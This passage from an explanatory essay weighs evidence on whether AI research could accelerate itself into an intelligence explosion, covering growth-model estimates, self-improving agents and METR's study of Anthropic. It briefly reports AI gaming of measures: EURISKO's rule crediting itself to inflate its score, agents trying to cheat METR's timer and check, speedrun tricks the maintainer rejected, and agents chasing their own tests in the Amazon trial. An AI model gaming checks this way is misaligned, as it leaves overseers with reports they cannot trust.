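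In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers who produced the growth. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of highly skilled workers, so equipment spending counts as researchers too.

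The most famous case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is computer chips. From the early 1970s to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, which is steady growth of 35 percent a year. The research effort behind that growth rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or nearly 7 percent a year. The paper also reports falling research productivity in farming, medicine and the US economy as a whole.

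The figures behind the 18-fold fall also give a very high r of about 5, because transistor counts doubled about 21 times in that period while research effort doubled only a little over four times. The fall is therefore weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it sounds. Chip progress didn't accelerate despite this high r, because companies had to hire the extra engineers, as Intel did.

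For the whole US economy, Bloom and his colleagues' estimates imply an r of about 0.3. Research productivity fell there, but it also fell in the previous case, where r was far above 1. Everyone should therefore expect productivity to fall in AI research, and the fall doesn't settle whether AI labour can keep up.

### From two growth rates to r

In the equation that allows for duplicated work, software grows faster when research effort rises and slower when ideas get harder to find. If growth has been steady, the two effects must have cancelled out, which means that λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of software. Since r is λ/β,

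r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

These are continuous growth rates, so something that triples every year grows at ln 3, or 1.10, and something that doubles grows at ln 2, or 0.69. If efficiency triples each year while effort doubles, r is 1.10 ÷ 0.69, or about 1.6. With the two rates swapped, r is about 0.63. Cunningham and colleagues consider steady growth a reasonable assumption for the past, but they don't expect it to hold if self-improvement changes the pace of progress.

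*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, lists the main published estimates. The last column of the table gives the basic model's result for each central estimate.

| Estimate | Based on | Central value of r | Range | Time per doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 |
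| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | several areas of software | none given | 1–4 | 1.00 to 0.59 |

Most of the central values are above 1, and the one for language models, the most relevant field, is well above it. But most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. The estimates also aren't independent, since Anson Ho worked on three of the five, Tom Davidson worked on two, and two come from computer vision.

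The input is also hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each field. As Chan and colleagues point out, a narrow definition of a field leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas it uses, while a broad one includes people who contributed nothing. This distorts r only if the number of people counted and the number who contributed grew at different rates. They probably did during a boom, because newcomers join the fashionable field while the older fields that supply many of its ideas grow slowly.

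### Two conditions instead of one

The basic model counts only total research labour, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

He therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. People do the remaining tasks, and extra work on some tasks can't easily make up for a shortage of work on others. In his model, a software intelligence explosion requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough.

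If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything back. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output can't exceed

output of the people alone × (share of tasks that need people)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. If half the tasks need people, the limit is then about six times what the people could produce alone. If a tenth of them do, it is about 370 times.

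If AI becomes more capable but its software doesn't become more efficient, it can do more kinds of work, but the same computers can't run any more of it. The same amount of AI labour then has to cover more tasks. Efficiency gains let those computers run more AI researchers, which has the same effect as population growth. Without these gains, the AI workforce stays the same size while ideas get harder to find.

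Each condition has its own version of r, and both values must be above 1. Tadepalli calculates r for efficiency by dividing its growth rate, 0.92 a year, by the growth rate of staff at the leading AI companies, 0.86 a year, which gives 1.07.

The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to a growth rate of 1.17, which is based on how fast the cost of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on difficult science questions has fallen, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The other half is divided equally among 0.99 for training language models, 0.92 for training image classifiers and 0.09 for the part of language-model progress that doesn't depend on scale. The 0.09 comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who attributed most of the progress up to 2023 to changes that help more on bigger computers. Using only the 0.09 would give an r of 0.10, while using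 only the 1.17 would give 1.36.

The next table shows how r changes across the range that Tadepalli considers for efficiency growth, with staff growth held at 0.86.

| Efficiency growth per year | Yearly improvement | r for efficiency | Time per doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 1.5 times | 0.49 | 2.1 |
| 0.92 | 2.5 times | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| 2.02 | 7.5 times | 2.35 | 0.67 |

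At the low end, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and progress soon fades. At the high end, each doubling takes a third less time than the one before. At the central estimate, progress accelerates, but a 7 percent drop in efficiency growth would be enough to make it slow down instead.

Capability is harder to estimate, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead, in four steps:

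1. Since 2023, the time horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days, which is a growth rate of 1.93 a year.
2. About 46 percent of that growth comes from better software and the rest from larger training runs. Only the software part would continue on a fixed stock of computers.
3. Judging by how long METR's tasks take people, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people.
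4. Because tasks don't easily replace one another, reducing the share that needs people raises the limit on research output more than proportionally.

Together these give a capability return of 3.45, far above the threshold. The third step is the weakest, because it relies on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, none of them longer than 18.5 hours. If the estimate includes every task longer than one hour, each doubling automates only about 30 percent of the remaining work, and the capability return falls to about 1.4. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks, so succeeding at an eight-hour test is easier than taking over eight-hour jobs at an AI company.

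Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them. The capability condition alone held in 37 percent, the efficiency condition alone in 7 percent, and neither in the remaining 7 percent. He says the 49 percent isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the inputs to cover the published evidence, which is noisy and describes past research.

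A more reliable result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all five other inputs together would remove 24 percent.

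The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which makes its results too favourable to an explosion if experiments are a serious bottleneck. It may also understate the effect of exceptional ability, because an AI with far better research judgement than any person counts only as a more efficient worker on the same task. Tadepalli's own objection about Radford therefore still applies within each task.

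### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback at AI companies is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration. Their condition depends on the product of three factors described earlier: the return to research, the effect of AI capability on research effort, and the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability.

They set the return to research, r, at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have staff numbers and the supply of chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Doubling training efficiency adds about 4.5 points to that score.

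With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double how much research a company gets done, which works out to about 15 percent more research productivity per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 percent more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. It wasn't clear then that AI sped up engineering at all, but Anthropic staff have since reported that it makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, so the loop has a little over half the strength it needs.

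Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Staff estimated their own productivity, and they did so for Claude Mythos Preview, not the model whose score is used in the calculation. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. With a twofold gain, the loop would have to be about 3.6 times as strong as it is now.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) uses the same model and concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly compared with other technologies, but sees no evidence that a sudden explosion will happen soon.

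The model easily produces a gap of that size. Making researchers four times as productive raises total research effort less than fourfold, because research also needs computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay accounted for about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour has a weight of one-third, a fourfold gain in labour raises total research effort by only 59 percent, and the loop has to become 5.3 times as strong. If the gain was only twofold, the loop has to become almost 11 times as strong.

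But these figures are averages since early 2025, and the effect of AI on research has probably been growing, so they probably understate its current strength. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last 8 of the 16 points, research productivity would have risen by 19 percent per point over those 8 points, which is above the threshold.

The result also depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold improvement per year, but list estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold. The table keeps their other figures the same.

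| Yearly improvement in efficiency | r | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

Gundlach and colleagues estimated the two lowest rates, for small and large models respectively. The highest is Anson Ho's 2026 estimate for the whole process of developing a model. If that estimate were right, the observed gain of 9 percent per point would be enough that AI progress should already be accelerating, even without more chips or staff.

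Two of the nine economists who wrote the paper, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR and describe it as a first draft. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. "Very loose" is a fair description, because replacing one published figure with another reverses the calculation's answer.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are also sceptical. They find that AI progress has sped up, but each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. Their model of self-improvement leads them to conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. This is evidence against the most optimistic views, in which improvements never get harder to find. But the cost per unit normally rises when each unit is a proportional improvement. It also rose for chips, where r was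 about 5.

All these calculations leave out the revenue from AI. Better AI earns more, which pays for more chips and data, and those make AI better still. In a fuller version of their model, Cunningham and colleagues add these economic loops to the software loop, so the total can exceed 1 even if the software loop alone doesn't. Progress could then accelerate without a software intelligence explosion. They expect the economic loops to be slower because they depend on building chips and data centres.

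### Why the answers differ

Chan and colleagues expect stronger feedback. They conclude that diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion, though they warn that the data are limited and the models simple. They agree that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold yet, but think the gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

Their calculation starts from the point at which AI does all the research. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and so r ≈ 1.39. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

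They also assume that doubling the software level doubles the effective number of researchers. This sets s, the returns to intelligence, at 1. The figures that Cunningham and colleagues use imply an s of only 0.56 for today's AI companies, even with the generous fourfold gain in productivity. Progress accelerates if r × s is above 1, so the two papers' assumptions can be combined.

| | s = 1 (Chan and colleagues) | s = 0.56 (Cunningham and colleagues) |
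|---|---|---|
| r = 1.39 (Chan and colleagues) | 1.39 | 0.78 |
| r = 1 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.00 | 0.56 |

Changing s makes a bigger difference than changing r. With Chan and colleagues' r but the current value of s, progress would slow. With Cunningham and colleagues' r and an s of 1, progress would be exactly at the threshold.

Much of the disagreement therefore arises because the values of s describe different periods. The lower s describes companies where people still do or direct much of the research, so better AI improves only part of the process. As AI takes over more of the work, s should rise, but it is unclear whether it will reach 1.

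Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate this. They cite figures from 2023 that imply a model one index point better is worth roughly 15 to 30 percent more copies of the old one. If running AI researchers were the only cost of research, s would be between about 1 and 2. If two-thirds of the budget still went on experiments, s would be between about 0.3 and 0.7. This assumes that companies divide their budgets efficiently, so that an input's share of spending reflects how much it contributes. The figures are old and combine two separate studies, but they suggest that full automation could bring s up to 1 only if experiments took up a small share of the budget.

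Chan and colleagues' forecast of a tenfold speed-up in a year and a half also depends on λ being 1.40. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers working at the same time more than doubles the rate of progress, because they help each other. Such a value is hard to reconcile with the evidence from groups of AI agents, for which Ord estimated a λ of 0.5 to 0.7.

Keeping r at 1.39 but lowering λ to 1 delays the tenfold speed-up from 17 months to about 23. At a λ of 0.5 it takes about 44 months, and software has to double about 24 times instead of nine. That is a 17-million-fold improvement, so progress is much more likely to reach some limit before then. An r above 1 is therefore not enough to predict a fast explosion.

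Most estimates of r measure how much less computation it takes to train a model of a given ability, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much computation it takes to use one. Prices for using models of a fixed ability have fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. An r estimated from these prices would be very large, partly because the prices also reflect cheaper hardware and extra training computation that makes models cheaper to use. On a fixed stock of computers, that extra training would leave less computing power for running the AI researchers.

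### Whether r would stay the same

All the estimates come from years when computing power grew very quickly, so those that count only people as an input may be too high. The choice of input makes a large difference. With efficiency growing at 0.92 a year, Tadepalli's figures give the following values.

| What counts as research effort | Growth per year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the whole sector | 0.21 | 4.4 |
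| All staff at leading AI companies | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| Staff and computing power for experiments | 1.15 | 0.80 |

Headcount gives only a rough idea of how fast AI labour is growing. In the first two rows, the staff of a few fast-growing companies more than doubled each year, while research and engineering staff across the sector grew by about 23 percent. Both groups produce ideas that end up in leading models. Company headcounts also include people who sell products or manage offices, and they don't show whether new researchers are as good as earlier ones.

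In the third row, computing power has two-thirds of the weight and labour one-third. The r of 0.80 is the return when both inputs grow together. In a software intelligence explosion, only labour would grow, so the return would be a third of that, or about 0.27. The return to labour would exceed 1 only if the combined r were above 3, and only the upper ends of a few published ranges are that high.

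AI labour should now also count as a research input. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Suppose such use made up 5 percent of research spending on average, while staff and experiments continued to grow threefold a year. Total research effort would then have grown about 37 percent faster than staff and experiments alone. If efficiency had still tripled each year, r would have been 0.73 instead of 1. An AI company could therefore see steady progress and conclude that nothing had changed, even though its research effort was yielding less.

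Some errors instead make the estimates too low. Chan and colleagues note that most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools and further training in particular skills. Counting these would raise the estimated growth of efficiency, and therefore r. A better model may also contribute in ways that no number of weaker ones could, which would make s higher than Chan and colleagues assume.

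Finally, r has to fall below 1 eventually, and nobody knows how quickly. Chan and colleagues add that researchers have mostly tested these growth models on economies growing by a few percent a year, far more slowly than AI software would grow in an explosion.

How much such a fall would matter depends on the starting value of r. Suppose the first doubling of software takes 4.5 months, λ is 1, and r falls by 0.1 with each further doubling. If r starts at 1.89, the central estimate for language models, software improves a thousandfold in about 18 months, and progress becomes nearly seven times as fast before it begins to slow. If r starts at 1.2, progress becomes only about 20 percent faster and stops accelerating after about three doublings.

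## What happened when programs were set to improve AI

All these estimates of r come from research that people did or directed. Researchers have also had programs try to improve AI, sometimes including the programs themselves, and recorded the results.

An early attempt was EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford in the late 1970s and early 1980s. His previous program, AM, explored elementary mathematics with a fixed set of heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking at extreme cases of any promising concept. It found familiar ideas such as prime numbers, but then found little more. Lenat thought the rules no longer suited the new concepts, so he designed EURISKO to revise its own rules as well.

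EURISKO's best-known success was designing fleets that won the national championship of Traveller, a science-fiction wargame, in 1981 and 1982. Lenat went through its results each morning and threw out the poor ideas, and he said that neither he nor the program could have won alone. In an early case of cheating by a program, one of EURISKO's rules raised its own score by adding itself to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable.

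EURISKO eventually stalled too. In a 1984 paper, Lenat and John Seely Brown explained that AM's concepts were short pieces of code, and a small change to one often produced another meaningful concept. Its rules of thumb were longer, and small changes usually turned them into nonsense. EURISKO stored its rules in a form that reduced this problem. Lenat later concluded that the program also needed a huge amount of everyday knowledge, and he spent the next decades on Cyc, a project to write that knowledge down.

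Language models help with both problems. They have absorbed a lot of everyday knowledge, and the changes they suggest to a program usually make sense.

### An agent that edits its own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code and checks the changes with tests instead of proofs. In each iteration, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

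The agent could change its tools and its way of working, but not the underlying language model or the procedure for picking agents from the archive. Some of its changes were simple, such as replacing a few lines of a file instead of the whole file. It also began to make several attempts at a task and choose the best one.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, up from 20 percent. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, the success rate rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The Polyglot result was 38 percent in the system's own tests, but they used only 50 tasks, and picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates a gain.

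Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents couldn't help make later improvements. Its gains tapered off quickly. With self-improvement, the best SWE-bench agent descended from one created in iteration 56, so the system was still finding improvements well into the run. This is decent evidence that earlier improvements helped produce later ones, at least for a while. Nobody knows whether a longer run would have continued to improve, and a single SWE-bench run already took about two weeks.

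The researchers then gave the original and final agents different language models, without any further self-improvement.

| Language model | SWE-bench score, original agent | SWE-bench score, final agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The newer Claude model did no better than the older one with the original code, but scored 9.5 points higher with the improved code. The value of a better model therefore depends on the software around it, which makes it hard to say how much of a gain comes from each.

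Later systems can change more of themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools while it works on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also change the procedure they use to make changes.

### A small saving in Gemini's training

The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't improve its language model or make it cheaper to train. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, did so on a small scale. Gemini language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the system bases further proposals on the most promising programs.

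Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system made one important piece of Gemini's code 23 percent faster by finding a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication. This cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent, so the code must have accounted for only about 5 percent of training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

Doubling the speed of training would take 69 savings of 1 percent each. Tripling it every year, which is roughly how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown, would take about 109 a year, or two a week. AlphaEvolve reduced the work on such code from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments, but training Gemini 1 percent faster does very little to speed up the search for the next improvement.

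A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system is regularly used in designing chips, but gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. It also reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Gemini's earlier gain was only 1 percent, probably in large part because Google's engineers had already put great effort into making its training fast.

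### What people achieved in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun measures this effect of the starting point better than the other trials, because it has a long public record of human work. Contestants train a small, 124-million-parameter language model until its prediction error on a fixed sample of text falls to a set level. They all use the same hardware, eight graphics processors, and the shortest training time wins. They can change almost anything else, including the network's design and the order of the training data.

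Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up. METR (2026) estimated how much work this took. Two of the most successful contestants said they spent 142 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8 percent improvement, or about 14 hours per 1 percent. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each record from the code and discussions. Claude's estimates were too low for the six records METR could check, so METR scaled them all up.

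The total was about 1,650 hours, worth around $250,000 at $150 an hour. Up to about the 19th record, each 1 percent improvement cost roughly $200. After that, it cost about $2,500, or 16 hours of work.

Most of the twelvefold rise came from a shift from imported ideas to invented ones, rather than from ideas getting harder to find. In an earlier note, METR (2026) traced where the ideas came from. Nearly all of the first 20 records used techniques imported or adapted from existing work, whereas about a third of the later ones used ideas that contestants had invented. Other people had already developed the imported ideas, and METR estimated that an invented improvement took about eight times as much work per 1 percent as an imported one.

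After the 19th record, the cost per 1 percent gain stayed roughly flat while training speed more than doubled. The contestants said that good ideas were getting scarcer but that their intuition and tools had improved enough to compensate. METR found the steady cost surprising and doubted that it would hold over a wider range.

These figures don't determine r, even for this one contest, because r depends on what counts as research effort. Speed rose by about 1.2 doublings from the 19th record to the 82nd, and the table shows how r changes with the definition of effort.

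| What counts as earlier effort | Growth in total effort | r |
|---|---|---|
| Only work on the speedrun, about $50,000 | 2.3 doublings | about 0.5 |
| The same, plus $1 million of outside research | 0.25 doublings | nearly 5 |

The $1 million figure is only an example, but contestants clearly relied on a lot of outside research. If the cost of each 1 percent had stopped rising, r would in effect be infinite. The same record is therefore consistent with either a fizzle or an explosion, depending on the assumptions.

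### What AI agents added to it

METR then gave six AI models the code from the 78th record, which already trained a model in 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its own running costs and on experiments with 32 graphics processors. METR kept the timer and the final check out of the agents' reach because agents had tried to cheat in earlier versions of the task.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested their programs. The other four models made real improvements. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would have produced a gain of about 4 percent.

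METR summarises each result as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same gain. The agent is better value at smaller budgets and the person at larger ones. The horizon depends heavily on the estimate of human costs.

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 (METR's estimate) | $3,300 | $2,300 |
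| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR's estimate of the human cost could well be too low. One contestant also mentioned about 500 hours of thinking and talking about the speedrun, spread over 18 records, and the estimate leaves out this time, which comes to nearly 28 hours per record. Including such work could roughly double the human cost per 1 percent and make the agents look better by comparison.

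But some of the agents' gains were of little use. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. He rejected tricks such as stopping the moment the model reached the target error. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but described most of the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of which adjusted the same few settings.

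Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of most agents' costs. The two contestants had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, and one told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR blames some of the agents' spending on its own setup, which kept all the processors available even when an agent didn't need them. It doesn't think cheaper experiments would have made the final gains much bigger.

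For the newer models, each doubling of spending added roughly the same amount of speed. If the doubling from $5,000 to $10,000 added a quarter of a percentage point, a further hundredfold increase, to $1 million, would add only about 1.7 points.

These results are already dated. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR didn't test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. METR also tested agents working alone, whereas researchers usually work with them. Before the trial, four records had listed an AI agent alongside a human contestant. One of those agents found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a mistake people had missed for months.

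### Much larger gains from an easier start

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI model, while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

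Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up and the speedrun's 1.5 percent speed-up can both be accurate, because Anthropic's code starts with far more room for improvement. The person in Anthropic's comparison doubles the speed twice in four to eight hours, while one doubling in the speedrun would take about 1,100 hours at 16 hours per 1 percent. Anthropic says the size of its speed-up depends on the starting code and warns against reading it as a real-world training speed-up.

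Comparing the models is more useful because they all had the same task. In less than a year, the gain rose from 1.6 doublings to 5.7. But the last doublings were probably harder to find than the first, and Anthropic doesn't say how long a person would need to reach a 52-fold gain. The test therefore shows that Claude became much better at this work, but not how much more research it could do.

### Agents that train other models

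Capability is harder to measure than speed, because a better score may not mean a better model. In *A-Evolve-Training* (2026), Shi, He and colleagues had agents at Amazon improve a 30-billion-parameter language model's ability to solve logic puzzles. The model competed with about 4,000 other entries in a public contest.

In each round, eight agents started from the same model and training code. One repeated the standard training to measure how much results varied by chance, and the other seven tried different changes to the data or training method. Another agent used the results to rewrite the plan for the next round. The agents couldn't change the starting code, the tests or the basic rules for planning.

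| Round | Score on the system's own tests | Score on the contest's leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87. The gain per round fell from 0.02 to 0.01, but the scores have only two decimal places, so that is weak evidence of a slowdown.

In round 3, the agents found ways to do much better on their own tests, but the leaderboard score barely changed. The planning agent then stopped asking for higher scores on those tests and looked for changes that might lower them while raising the leaderboard score. Shi and colleagues consider this reversal more important than the final score. It shows that an automated system can recover from chasing a bad measure, but this one recovered only because it had a better measure to consult. People had already written rules instructing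 the planning agent to trust the leaderboard over its own tests.

Shi and colleagues ran the campaign only once and never added the improved model to the agents doing the research, so its gains couldn't speed up later rounds. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, similarly says in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that programs have refined themselves through feedback for decades, but that the hard part is doing the research needed to create more powerful successors.

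In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten hours and one graphics processor to improve each of four small language models. They also wrote detailed procedures for planning, preparing data, training and testing. With these procedures, an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised its score from 12.13 to 19.58 without any change to its own language model. An agent that seems to have reached its limit may therefore only need better instructions, though in this case people supplied them.

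Anthropic also tried agents on a more open-ended problem, how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the performance gap between training with poor supervision and training on correct answers. A group of Claude agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

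### Why gains flatten and what restarts them

METR explains the flattening with what it calls an apple-picking model. An agent that can find only certain kinds of improvement finds them quickly and cheaply, and then has few left within reach. Running it a second time doesn't double the gain, because it mostly finds the same ones. A person works more slowly but can find other kinds, and so overtakes the agent at larger budgets. A stronger AI model can find improvements that a weaker one can't, so its gains continue for longer.

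Gains can therefore flatten because few improvements remain, or because the agent can't find the remaining ones. In the speedrun, people had found further improvements by July that the agents missed, so the agents' gains flattened while there were still improvements to find. In the Amazon trial, the best human entry was only 0.01 ahead, so there may have been little left to find with that model and test.

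The renewed progress with a stronger model is encouraging for those who expect an intelligence explosion, but AI companies built all of the stronger models outside these trials, with large research staffs and growing supplies of chips. For the feedback to sustain itself, each model would have to find enough improvements to produce the next one before its own progress stalls.

The gains in the speedrun were far too small. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, a 1.5 percent improvement in training efficiency corresponds to only about a tenth of the gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But $10,000 is a tiny budget for an AI company, which could have agents work on many parts of its training at once. A hundred independent gains of 1.5 percent would multiply efficiency by about 4.4, if that many exist.

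To estimate r for automated research, researchers would need several rounds in which the improved system does the next round's work, and a record of the effort behind each doubling. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closest, but its coding score doesn't measure how much research an agent can do. METR's method could supply the record of effort. If agents become better value than people at every budget, there will be no expenditure horizon to measure. METR proposes to track the cost of each 1 percent when agents do the work instead.

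## What the AI companies' research record shows

AI companies use their own models in much of their research, so their internal records cover far more work than any of these trials. Anthropic let METR study its records from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks on the study. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

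METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Its main conclusion is that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main conclusion at length.

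### How METR arrived at a doubling

Anthropic measures its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. By the published estimate, they have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Index points are roughly logarithmic in training efficiency, with each doubling adding about 4.5 points by Cunningham and colleagues' conversion. If a year's progress used to equal a threefold improvement in efficiency, a year that added twice as many points would equal a ninefold improvement.

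The estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October. Zvi concedes that the released models alone could also fit a single jump in progress, with Claude Mythos Preview, and the old rate otherwise. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR attributes its higher figure to the newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

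The method of analysis matters even more. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the tests. When METR includes models from other companies, the estimate falls to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier models scored below their true ability, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 could be too low. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't cover this uncertainty about method, so the speed-up could be much smaller.

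The old rate could also be a poor baseline. METR notes that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The tests use tasks that a program or a language model can grade, which are also the easiest tasks to train on. METR warns that progress on "messy" tasks may not have sped up as much. The journalists Chan and Huamani report this warning in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* and add that METR's own team disagreed about some of the evidence.

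### Whether AI caused the speed-up

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but says other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. It is much more confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration.

If that is right, the speed of software progress must have more than doubled. Suppose Tadepalli's split for METR's time horizons also used to apply to Anthropic's index scores, so that of every 100 points gained, 46 came from better software and 54 from larger training runs. If the company now gains 200 points in the same time and larger training runs still contribute 54, software contributes 146, about 3.2 times as much as before. With the lower estimate of 1.4, the company would gain 140 points, and software progress would be about 1.9 times as fast.

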